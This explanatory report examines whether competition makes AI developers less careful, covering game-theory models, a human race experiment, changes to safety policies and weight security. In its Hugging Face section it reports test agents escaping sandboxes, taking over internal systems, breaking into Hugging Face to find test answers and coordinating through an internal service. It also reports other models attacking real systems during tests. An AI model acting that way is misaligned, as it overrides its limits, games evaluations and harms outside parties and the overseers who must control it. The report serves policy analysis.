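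Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through an outside evaluator such as METR, which measures what AI models can do. Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators that sort of access in September 2026. But racing remains stable at every delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so an evaluator can make mutual restraint possible but can't guarantee it.

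In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why such a preference may not be enough to bring about a pause. In its model, each of two firms advances at full speed until it stops, after which it can never resume. The danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it disappears once both firms have stopped. They then keep earning profits from what they have already built.

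If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows that the other is rational, the race ends at or before a definite point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and, no longer threatened, will prefer to stop too. Competition can still do harm, because the frontier advances at least as far as a monopolist would have taken it, and may go further.

Delay and distrust can undo this. In an example with a discount rate of 0.1 and a hazard rate of 1 (10% a year and a 63% chance of disaster within a year, if time is measured in years), a firm gets the equivalent of 10 years of current profits if both firms stop, about 1.2 years if both race forever, and about 0.7 years if it stops but its rival never does. With so much to gain, two firms that fully trust each other's rationality will eventually stop as long as news of a stop takes less than 15 years on average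 to arrive.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a rival might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. If a firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, the outcome depends on the average delay in an unexpected way:

| Average delay before a firm learns that its rival has stopped | Outcome for two rational firms |
|---|---|
| About 2.3 to 4 years | They may both stop immediately, or race until disaster |
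| About 7 months to 2.3 years | They always race until disaster |
| Less than about 7 months | Stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the chance of endless racing falls as news gets faster |

Moderately fast news makes matters worse because it gives firms a reason to wait. A firm can keep racing past the agreed stopping date, check whether its rival has stopped, and stop only then. If both firms plan to do this, neither stops. News has to arrive even faster before a firm will risk stopping first in the hope that its rival will soon see this and follow. Even with instant news, there is up to a 30% chance at this level of trust that two rational firms race forever.

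The two papers also treat danger differently, which affects whether fear makes firms stop sooner. In the main version of *Racing to Ruin*, a higher hazard always makes firms stop earlier. Fudenberg and Koh sketch a variant in which the danger persists after everyone has stopped. Firms then respond to how quickly the danger is growing, and a high but steady danger can prolong the race because they have little left to lose. If powerful models remain dangerous after training stops, alarming a developer about its existing models will not necessarily make it more careful with the next one.

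### Whether rivals should see each other's work

Armstrong and colleagues found that competition is safest when capabilities are unknown, whereas in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, hidden capabilities make it harder for competitors to hold back. The two models have opposite results mainly because competitors in each have different opportunities to use what they learn.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their precautions only once, so a team that finds a rival close behind can cut corners but can't threaten to respond to what the rival does later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep choosing and learn whether a rival has sped up. They can then respond, which deters the rival from speeding up in the first place. A small lead is also worth little to these firms, so they are less alarmed to learn that a rival is close behind.

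People tend to use "transparency" for two kinds of information that would be better kept separate: how capable a rival is, and whether it is keeping to a limit. Learning how capable a rival is can push a firm to speed up development when small leads are decisive. But a firm needs to know whether its rival is keeping to a limit before it can make its own restraint conditional on the rival's, and an evaluator's report on an unreleased model may reveal both. An evaluator could in principle confirm that a developer had stayed within an agreed rate of progress without publishing the model's scores, though competitors would have to trust the evaluator's word.

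Even in Armstrong and colleagues' model, secrecy is not always safer. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, when the range of capabilities equals what a team could gain by dropping all precautions, their formulas give a 56% risk of disaster if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are public. The risk falls to zero if teams don't know even their own capabilities, but real developers know something about their own models. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, which is close to Fudenberg and Koh's point.

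On balance, the case for openness about conduct looks stronger when developers interact repeatedly and can change course. It weakens if one of them expects a single breakthrough to settle the contest, because a threat to race afterwards would not deter that developer. It also weakens if they distrust each other so much that each waits for proof that the other has stopped.

### A game of safe and unsafe moves

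Researchers can't test these models on real developers, but they can have people play a simplified race. The game comes from *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Two players compete over many rounds, choosing safe or unsafe play in each. Safe play costs something and moves a player forward at speed 1. Unsafe play costs nothing and moves a player faster, for example at speed 1.5, but the more often players choose it, the more likely they are to suffer a setback and lose everything.

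When the prize for winning is so large that little else matters, two unsafe players who finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones do better on average as long as the risk from constant unsafe play is below 1 − 1/1.5, or 33%. But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, which makes unsafe play attractive at much higher risks. In Han and colleagues' simulations, players copy whoever is earning more, and unsafe play spreads until the risk reaches 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the players would all earn more by being safe, but they become unsafe anyway. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that regulation helps there. Below 33%, they think regulation would do harm by slowing useful innovation.

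That last conclusion needs care, because their measure of welfare is the players' average earnings, which leaves out harm from accidents to people outside the race. The result also depends on the prize being near. If the prize is so distant that earnings in each round matter more, safe play usually wins, and under their model, encouraging risk-taking is better when the risk is low.

More competitors widen the dilemma zone, since a larger group is more likely to contain someone who is always unsafe. But Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) find in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* that unsafe play becomes less common when a few players have many connections and most have few. Arranging the players in a regular grid makes almost no difference. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators might be able to influence a whole industry through a small number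 of well-connected firms.

### What people did in the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a version of this game online. They recruited 471 participants and included 338 in their main analysis. Each participant played as a company. A safe move advanced the company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. An unsafe move also earned more immediately, 2.4 units instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one.

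The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk of a setback was the share of the player's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had played unsafe half the time faced a 30% risk.

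Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, and neither held. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but from the second round on, participants chose the unsafe option 56% of the time at either level. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among gambles, to predict their play, but it did not.

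The prize may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who makes one unsafe move wins the whole prize and earns 110.4 units, at one-ninth of the maximum risk. Expected earnings are then about 103 units with a maximum of 60% and 99 with a maximum of 90%, so one unsafe move is well worth making in both cases. If both players always played unsafe, however, each would earn an average of only 27 units with the 60% maximum and 7 with the 90% maximum.

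The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing that behaviour differed from their original model. Unsafe play rose to 64%, a significant difference from the other two groups in a simple comparison. But 69% of this group's participants were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the 60% and 90% groups, and the difference in unsafe play is no longer significant in regressions that allow for nationality and other characteristics. At this level of risk, two players who are always unsafe also earn slightly more than two who are always safe, so unsafe play isn't necessarily a failure to cooperate.

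The findings that Fernández Domingos and Han emphasise come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns that were not predicted beforehand. People were more likely to make an unsafe move after their rival had made one. In one regression, this multiplied the odds by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. People whose first move was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe moves later. The researchers had registered in advance a type of regression that allows each pair its own general level of unsafe play. In that type, the effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large as in the comparable regression and narrowly misses statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore come from pairs that were unsafe throughout.

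The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, players who were behind chose unsafe more often, but this estimate applies to rounds after both players had chosen safe. It is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant without a control for the player's first move (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe move, the estimated relationship reverses, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe again. Fear of falling behind could plausibly explain some of the data, but a new experiment would have to confirm it.

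### From players to companies

The experiment gives some evidence that people base their caution on how cautious their rival is. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model need to do this to restrain each other, but it can also spread carelessness. Most participants soon faced an unsafe move by their rival, and the possibility of retaliation did not keep play safe.

The experiment cannot show that competition makes people less careful. Every participant had a rival and the same prize, so there was no group without competition to compare them with. Unsafe moves also paid at least 1.4 units more in every round, so some people may have chosen them for the money rather than to win the race. To measure the effect of racing, the researchers would have to change the size of the prize or remove the rival while keeping the rest of the game the same.

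It also leaves out the shared danger that produces restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, not rivals or anyone outside the game. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a developer would weigh a catastrophe that might destroy itself, its competitors and the public.

Companies also differ from the players in what they have at stake and what they know about their rivals. A player risked a few pounds over about 20 minutes and saw the rival's moves, progress and accumulated risk after each round. A developer risks billions of dollars and answers to directors, employees, customers and regulators, but often doesn't know what precautions its rivals are taking. It might be more careful than the players because it has a reputation to protect, or less careful because it suspects its rivals are secretly taking shortcuts.

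Replacing the players with AI models does not solve these problems. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and extended it to as many as five players. Models with similar overall rates of unsafe play responded differently to rivals and to their position in the race, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Some could recite the rules but failed to keep track of the race or calculate expected earnings. Presenting the same game differently could also change the models' choices. A more useful experiment would give human players a shared risk of disaster and vary how quickly they learn of each other's moves, to test directly whether openness helps them hold back.

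## What AI developers have done under competition

The behavior of real companies is harder to interpret than that of players in an experiment. A developer that weakens a safety promise or pauses a training run usually has several reasons, and it chooses which ones to announce. It may prefer to blame its rivals when it loosens a rule, because that sounds better than admitting it wanted to keep selling, and to credit its principles when it slows down. Companies' explanations are therefore worth checking against the timing of each decision and against motives they would have even without rivals.

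### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that linked levels of capability to sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels. Under the policy, the company would pause if a model was about to reach the next level before the matching safeguards were ready.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's promise always had an exception in a footnote. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor heading for imminent catastrophe. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover any case where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

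Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, and divided its safeguards into two lists. One contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, such as maintaining its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons. The other contains what it thinks the whole industry should do but will not promise to do alone. This industry list now includes security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to stop state-backed thieves from taking model weights.

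In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a nonbinding public roadmap of safety goals and a Risk Report every three to six months. In some cases, Anthropic may justify going ahead partly by arguing that other developers' models pose much of the danger anyway. The report must then describe what Anthropic knows about those competitors. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

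An appendix covers competitors directly. The last row of this table is the case it leaves out:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no rival is close | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every rival with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the rivals' protections, and delay until it can |
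| One rival adopts a better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, not necessarily with a delay |
| Rivals are close and at least one is careless | Nothing specific |

People who worry about racing have the missing case in mind. Anthropic partly filled the gap in April, when it added that it might pause in other circumstances too. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 8, says the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic called the April change mostly a clarification, and "strongly consider" leaves the decision entirely to the company.

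The first two commitments closely resemble behaviour in the formal models. In Armstrong and colleagues' race, the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows, and Anthropic likewise promises to delay only while it is ahead. The commitment to match careful rivals is like the conditional restraint of Fudenberg and Koh's firms and has the same weakness, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about every competitor's precautions and admits that it will often lack the information. Both commitments also have a high threshold. In version 3.0, a model counted as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. By version 3.4, it had to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress had to have doubled in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

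Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results. American politics had also turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, a single company could not implement some of the strictest safeguards, and RAND describes its highest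 security level as "currently not possible".

A monopolist would have had most of these problems too, including the difficulty of interpreting the biology tests and keeping out the best-equipped spies. But it could have waited for better tests and better security without being overtaken. Competition therefore does little to explain why the safeguards were hard to build, but it explains fairly well why Anthropic would no longer promise to stop until it had them. Revenue is another reason, since even a monopolist loses some when it stops. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it based the change on a forecast of what rivals would do, and it had a commercial interest in that forecast.

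Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but changed their minds. They argue that the old promise made releasing a model without adequate protection more damaging to Anthropic's reputation, and that an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. But they had never thought a pause likely. They also accept that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

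Critics argue that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation than it does, and they object that it still largely judges its own progress. They also worry that other companies could copy a weaker promise. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, and 11 companies besides Anthropic now have one.

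This is the clearest case of a developer withdrawing a safety promise and citing competition as the reason. However, Anthropic mainly changed a promise about the future and did not remove any existing protection.

### OpenAI's exception and the time for testing

OpenAI had written a similar exception ten months earlier. The April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, allows it to lower its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

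These conditions make the clause harder to abuse than Anthropic's old footnote, and the clause depends on something a rival has actually done. But if one careless company releases a dangerous model, every developer with such a clause has grounds to lower its standards to just above that company's. If they all did, the industry as a whole would be less careful than before. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI замедлила обучение своих сильнейших моделей на две недели* (2026).

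In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside testers days to assess new models, rather than the months earlier testers had. People familiar with the work said the tests had become less thorough, and linked this to pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI said that automation and other efficiencies had shortened the process. These accounts could both be true, because an automated test can cover in an afternoon what once took a team weeks, but some dangerous abilities emerge only after people have spent a long time with a model.

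Late reporting is harder to connect to competition. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, labelling it experimental, and published its safety report some weeks later. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that in September 2026 Google disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test the previous May, but only after the Wall Street Journal had asked. A rush to release might explain the first delay. Embarrassment or fear of lawsuits would explain the second as well as competition would, and even a monopolist could have those motives.

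Anthropic also abandoned a deadline it had set itself. In 2023 it promised to define the fourth of its safety levels, including the warning signs to test for, by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections but without the full definition of the fourth level. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a later revision. Anthropic had dropped the commitment that March. Its published record of changes doesn't mention rivals and gives a technical reason, which may be true, that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. Obsolete complained that the change was hard to notice because the main version history on Anthropic's website did not explicitly mention it, although a document linked from the same page did.

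### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models, some of them unreleased, could exploit flaws in software. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. They ran inside sandboxes, virtual computers meant to be cut off from the internet, but they got out. Some took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems, and some broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find answers to the test.

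OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | Agents reach the internet during training, and an internal team notices |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 4 to 8 | Agent activity crashes an internal service; the security team rebuilds it, tests resume and agents get out again |
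| July 11 | Agents run code on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| July 19 | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 to 21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and says so publicly |

OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion nine days after they first ran code at Hugging Face, and nearly eight weeks after they first reached the internet. But for most of that time, someone at the company knew part of what had happened. The team that saw the agents misbehave in May did not make the problem clear to the people who handled the July crash, and those people repaired the service without understanding that agents had been using it to pass messages.

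Several things failed together. The sandboxes could reach an internal service for installing software, which had flaws nobody knew about. OpenAI's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, covered many training runs but not these tests. OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around their restrictions.

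Immature methods explain the escape well. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks it had set, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI had not taught its models to stop reliably when a task was impossible, and it did not expect separate agents to pool their discoveries. It first regarded the incident mainly as a security problem, and only later as a case of models adopting strategies it did not want, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

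Three other developers, Anthropic, Meta and Google, disclosed similar accidents in which their models attacked real systems during tests. Irregular, the outside tester in Anthropic's case, was also testing Meta's model when a similar set-up error gave that model access to the internet. Accidents across the industry suggest that nobody yet knew how to run such tests safely, but they could equally have happened because all four developers were hurrying to compete with one another.

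Haste may better explain why OpenAI took so long to respond. There was a scientific reason to turn off filters that block attacks, because they would spoil a test of a model's ability to attack, but a monitor that only raises an alarm would not interfere with the test. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Such monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers and takes time to install, and both are motives for leaving it out. OpenAI's decision to continue after the June alert also suggests that it was reluctant to stop.

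None of this proves that competition was the cause. No public document shows anyone at OpenAI refusing to monitor the tests because a rival was close, and staff may have trusted the sandbox. Rapid growth would also explain why one team's warning did not reach another. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* reports that more than 1,200 agents were out of OpenAI's control for weeks. A company running experiments on that scale needs clear rules on who can stop one. OpenAI has since written such rules, under which responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert of the highest severity is false.

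In July, OpenAI said the main lesson was that security and safety "must keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI, Hugging Face tighten safeguards after AI model exploits vulnerabilities*. That statement is consistent with every explanation of why safety falls behind, including that the science is difficult and that the company will not wait for it.

Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September that developers often run their newest models internally without the safeguards they give the public versions. According to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), he thought that this and too little adversarial testing may have contributed to some of the recent incidents, though he did not say which ones.

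### Slowing down in late 2026

In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks for rewards, for two weeks on models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. One reason was the intrusion, and another was a test on August 7 in which an unreleased model, Astra, did so well that the company couldn't rule out a critical level of cyber risk. Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, said at the time that it would not pause, citing a 186-page safety report.

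OpenAI later said it had paused even though doing so hurt its competitive position and it didn't know whether other developers had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). But a company whose systems have just been broken into has urgent reasons to pause that have little to do with conscience. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reported that by late August, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and 15 states had told it to preserve its documents. The August pause is good evidence that a developer under competition can slow down after an accident, but weaker evidence that it would do so before one.

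On September 12, Amodei published his essay calling for slower AI progress. Four days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had announced his resignation from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Altman soon agreed with Amodei, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed a slowdown. KNBA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until 2027 because of safety concerns.

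Sceptics quoted by Hindustan Times suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic both had financial reasons to delay their share sales, given the rising cost of computing power. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI delayed for safety or commercial reasons. Anthropic went ahead without waiting, listing its shares on November 19 and raising about $81 billion.

The same newspaper account contains a rare example of one developer directly prompting another's work. Shortly before the September calls, OpenAI researchers saw online rumours that Anthropic's AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical problems, and set their own newest model to work on one. The episode shows that rivalry determined what a developer did that week, but not that anyone skipped a precaution.

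In late September, OpenAI disclosed another sandbox escape and paused training for the second time in three months, as Gioino reported. That autumn it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, OpenAI said that its new safety requirements slowed its releases. These included reviews before employees could use a model and before it could be released to the public.

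The 20% of extra computing power that OpenAI's monitoring uses is a share of the work it monitors, not of the company's total, as Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out. In 2024 Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving safety at least 20% of its computing resources, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*. Late in 2026 the company reportedly shifted 5 to 10% of its computing power to safety. Because that came on top of whatever share safety already had, it doesn't show whether OpenAI has kept its 2024 commitment. To judge that, outsiders would need to know safety's total share, and they would need a definition of safety work that excludes research a developer would have done anyway to improve its products.

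Anthropic's six-week postponement, announced on November 30, is the best example of restraint without an obvious trigger. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it, Mathur reported. The company had already transferred dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that train and run its models, in addition to the more than 100 employees it was moving. A developer racing its competitors would be expected to keep those people where they were. Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models, limited internal use of another, and planned to try waiting 14 days before using a newly trained, more capable model to help build stronger ones, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

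Smaller research projects continued during the delay, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). But he promised to extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

The timing allows other explanations for the delay. Anthropic announced it 11 days after its share sale, when it had plenty of money and no longer had to attract buyers for the offering. The same essay included a request that Congress pass laws to control the pace of development, which is more persuasive from a company that has just accepted a limit itself. OpenAI had also slowed some of its own work since the summer, which would have made waiting less risky. Anthropic has not given any of these as a reason, and they do not make the delay less real. But they suggest that a developer finds restraint easier when it is well funded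 and its rivals are not moving at full speed.

Anthropic cited cybersecurity risks when it limited its Mythos model to selected partners in April 2026. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* reported that its rival OpenAI sent investors a memo citing an analyst's suggestion that a shortage of computing power might have influenced the decision. OpenAI was trying to persuade those investors that its larger supply of chips gave it an advantage. The suggestion could still be right, since a company that can't serve everyone gives up little by limiting access.

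### Estimating the effect of rivals

Nobody can observe how Anthropic or OpenAI would have built the same models without competitors. This makes the pauses especially hard to interpret, because the argument about racing concerns how careful a developer is compared with how careful it would otherwise have been. OpenAI's two-week pause is consistent with competition having had no effect, but also with competition having shortened a pause that would otherwise have lasted, say, six months.

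The written policies are firmer evidence of competition's influence than the pauses. Two leading developers publicly wrote their competitors' behaviour into the rules for their own safeguards in advance, so competition plainly enters into these decisions. It is much less clear how often it changes the outcome. Among the episodes from 2025 and 2026, the withdrawal of Anthropic's promise is the only one in which the company itself named competition as a main reason. The reports of shortened testing at OpenAI rely on people who were not speaking for the company. Competition could plausibly have contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion, but nobody has demonstrated that it did.

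Internal messages from late June, when OpenAI's staff let the test continue, might show whether they were worried about a deadline or a rival. The Decoder reports that METR, the evaluation organisation, has called for independent investigations into why AI agents misbehave, including experiments that remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. Investigators cannot run such experiments on a company's management decisions, but they could collect testing times for many releases and check whether testing gets shorter when a competitor is about to launch, allowing for automation and for how dangerous each model is.

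Anthropic's appendix might one day allow a more direct comparison. The company has promised that if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety. Outsiders could then compare how it acts with how it acted when rivals were close, if Anthropic tells them it believes it is ahead.

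## Why developers protect model weights less than the threat requires

The theft of model weights hurts their owner as well as strangers, so even a developer that cares only about profit should want to guard them. A race gives it more reason to, since a thief could wipe out its lead. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic do not protect their weights well enough to stop a capable state, and Anthropic says so itself.

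Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models, but puts the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able to work it out from the weights.

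### RAND's five levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and sorted attackers into five groups by their resources. Each security level is a set of defences that would probably stop one of these groups:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
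| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies and similar groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The lower levels are mostly good practice that any careful company would recognise. At level 3, a developer also restricts how its own staff and systems access the weights. Most people who use a model don't need to read its weights, so the developer can have them run it through an interface that prevents them from copying the weights. The highest levels require much more drastic measures, such as isolated networks for training and research, and special hardware that can run a model without exposing its weights.

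RAND describes its groups of attackers as thresholds along a continuum, and its experts sometimes disagreed significantly. The scale gives companies and officials a common vocabulary, but the difference between "at level 3" and "slightly below level 3" is too fine to rely on much. The scale also measures how strong an attack a developer could withstand, but not how likely such an attack is.

### Guarding ideas

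Besides weights, developers have secret techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's scale to cover these secrets. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that stole the best of these techniques could save years of work.

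These insights are harder to guard than weights. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes and can stay on a few servers, but an important technique might be explained in a short conversation. It also exists in code, documents, messages and the memories of many employees. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an insight could leak. The people they consulted thought even weak attackers could easily exploit some of the human ones, such as an employee saying too much at a conference.

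Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information, staff and computer systems so that few people know the whole of anything important. It becomes stricter at each level. At level 3, a company formally classifies its data, watches for disloyal insiders, divides its network into separate parts and checks its suppliers. At levels 4 and 5, it may need sealed facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping, employees vetted to government standards, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

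Model weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, so a developer has to protect its weights to an appropriate level before it can protect the insights behind its models. The weights and insights don't need the same level of protection, however. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights.

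### Where the developers stand

The Financial Times first reported the assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level 3 on December 4, 2026. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House's National Security Council and has examined both companies' defences, says in Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

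In a risk report covering its models as of February 2026, Anthropic said it had designed its protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. It excluded "sophisticated insiders" and states that use newly discovered flaws. The report defined sophisticated insiders as anyone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process weights, so an insider needs no special skill to meet the definition. It is unclear whether the definition covers employees of cloud companies, who may have physical access to the machines but no permission to see the weights. RAND's level 3 covers insiders as well as criminals, so this exclusion may be one reason for the "slightly below" in the leaked rating.

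Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) kept the same limits. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company said that neither it nor any other leading developer could yet stop the attackers it had excluded. Anthropic listed the same ten controls as in February, including blocking unapproved software and requiring a second employee to approve access to weights. But it redacted its caveats on six of the ten without saying which, so outsiders can't tell how well the controls work in practice.

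Neither company disputed the rating in the replies that newspapers printed. Protothema reported that OpenAI called model security one of its main priorities and said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic said defending the most powerful models against states is a matter of national security that requires government and industry to cooperate. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* reported that Anthropic's spokesperson also cited the six-week postponement of its next model and strict new limits on using computers for development work.

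Much less is known about Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Anthropic's statement that no leading developer could stop the most capable attackers applies to them too, but Anthropic is their competitor and looks better if everyone has the same problem. For developers of open-weight models, weight security mostly stops mattering on release because, as RAND points out, there is no value in guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download.

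### How contractors reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had limited to selected partners, without stealing anything from Anthropic's servers. A few contractors who labeled training data for Anthropic through outside companies exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They then tried models unrelated to their assigned work.

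The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, Mythos Preview was reachable without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, cut off the contractors within 90 minutes, and fixed the flaw the same day. Nobody took weights or reached customers' data.

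This was much less serious than a theft of weights, because a developer can cancel a key but can't recall a copied model. The episode is more worrying as evidence about detection and about the number of companies a developer has to trust. Contractors who rate answers need some access to models, and a developer trying to improve its models quickly will probably want many contractors.

### The price in research time

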